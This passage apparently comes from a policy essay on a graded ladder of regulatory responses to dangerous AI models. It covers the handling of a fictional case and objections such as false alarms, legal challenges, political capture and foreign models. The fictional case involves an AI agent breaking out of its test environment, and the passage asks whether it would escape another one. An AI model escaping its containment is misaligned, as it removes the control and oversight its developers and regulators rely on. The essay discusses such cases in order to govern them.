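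The developer goes to court on Friday and argues that the agent did no lasting damage. The judge leaves the limit in place because it is narrow and short. The national AI institute then asks for access to the test environment. If the developer refuses, the director can renew the limit once, with written reasons. Any further renewal needs a court's approval, so that a 14-day limit can't continue for a year without proof.

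The developer cooperates. It finds that a contractor had accidentally connected the test environment to the internet, and fixes the mistake. On Monday 15 March the institute confirms that the fix works, and the director lifts the limit three days early. The hospital software company receives a written reply explaining what happened, and a version without the security details becomes public in April.

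A case can also stall after its immediate cause is fixed, which is harder to prevent. The institute has confirmed that this environment is closed, but has not established whether the agent would break out of another one. The director could ask for further tests, but no deadline applies now that the trigger has been dealt with. A system built around incidents will tend to close each case once somebody has found its immediate cause. Someone, perhaps the expert panel, should review the closed cases together every few months to look for patterns.

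### Objections

#### False alarms

Most alarms may turn out to be false, but a graded ladder limits the harm because a false alarm usually ends after a few questions. In the fictional case, the developers that had nothing to do with the attack lost a day or so of staff time. The ladder gives less protection to a company wrongly placed under a two-week limit, especially a small one whose only product is an agent. Compensation for clear mistakes would help, though a regulator that had to pay it might become too cautious.

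#### Experts who stop warning

If every warning led straight to a market ban, an expert who thought a danger only 10 per cent likely would probably stay silent. Under a ladder of escalating responses, the first step is a request for information, so that expert can warn with a clear conscience. This mostly removes that reason for silence, but it can't protect an expert from an angry employer or an expensive lawsuit. The law would also have to protect people who warn in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

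#### Legal challenge

Companies will challenge expensive measures in court, and they should be able to. A ladder helps the government defend a measure, because the government can show that it tried milder steps first. In the EU, a measure stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it, so a company can't win a delay simply by suing. In a country where an appeal suspends the measure automatically, a company could keep an unsafe model on sale for years. A ladder doesn't solve this problem, so the law that creates it would have to rule out automatic suspension.

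#### Political capture

A graded ladder doesn't solve political capture, and may add to it, because each step gives somebody a chance to apply pressure. A minister may protect a company that the government has funded, as the officials in the FlowGPT case were tempted to do, or use a weak warning to punish a company that criticised the government. Defaults and written reasons make quiet inaction harder, but they don't stop a minister who is willing to sign a bad refusal or who appoints a friend as director. Courts, a free press and a legislature that asks questions are better protection, but they work slowly.

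#### Models developed abroad

The ladder is weakest against a model from another country. The fictional law worked because the developer wanted to keep selling where the law applied. A large market such as the EU can rely on this, although no market can recall published weights. A small country might find that the developer leaves. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that when AI policy specialists met in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report, one participant doubted that a call from Carney to pause AI development would have any effect.

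For these cases a government can prepare its own defences. Shamir's officials wanted national agencies to review in advance how exposed hospitals, power grids and government systems were to AI attacks, so that the agencies would know what to protect first. Such a review is worth doing whoever built the model, and a government can carry it out without anyone's permission.

The country where the developer is based has far more control. The US export ban in June made Anthropic suspend two models, and no other government could have forced that as quickly. If a dangerous American model ignored the fictional country's limit, its minister could do no more than ask the US government for help, and no public agreement obliges the US government to reply.
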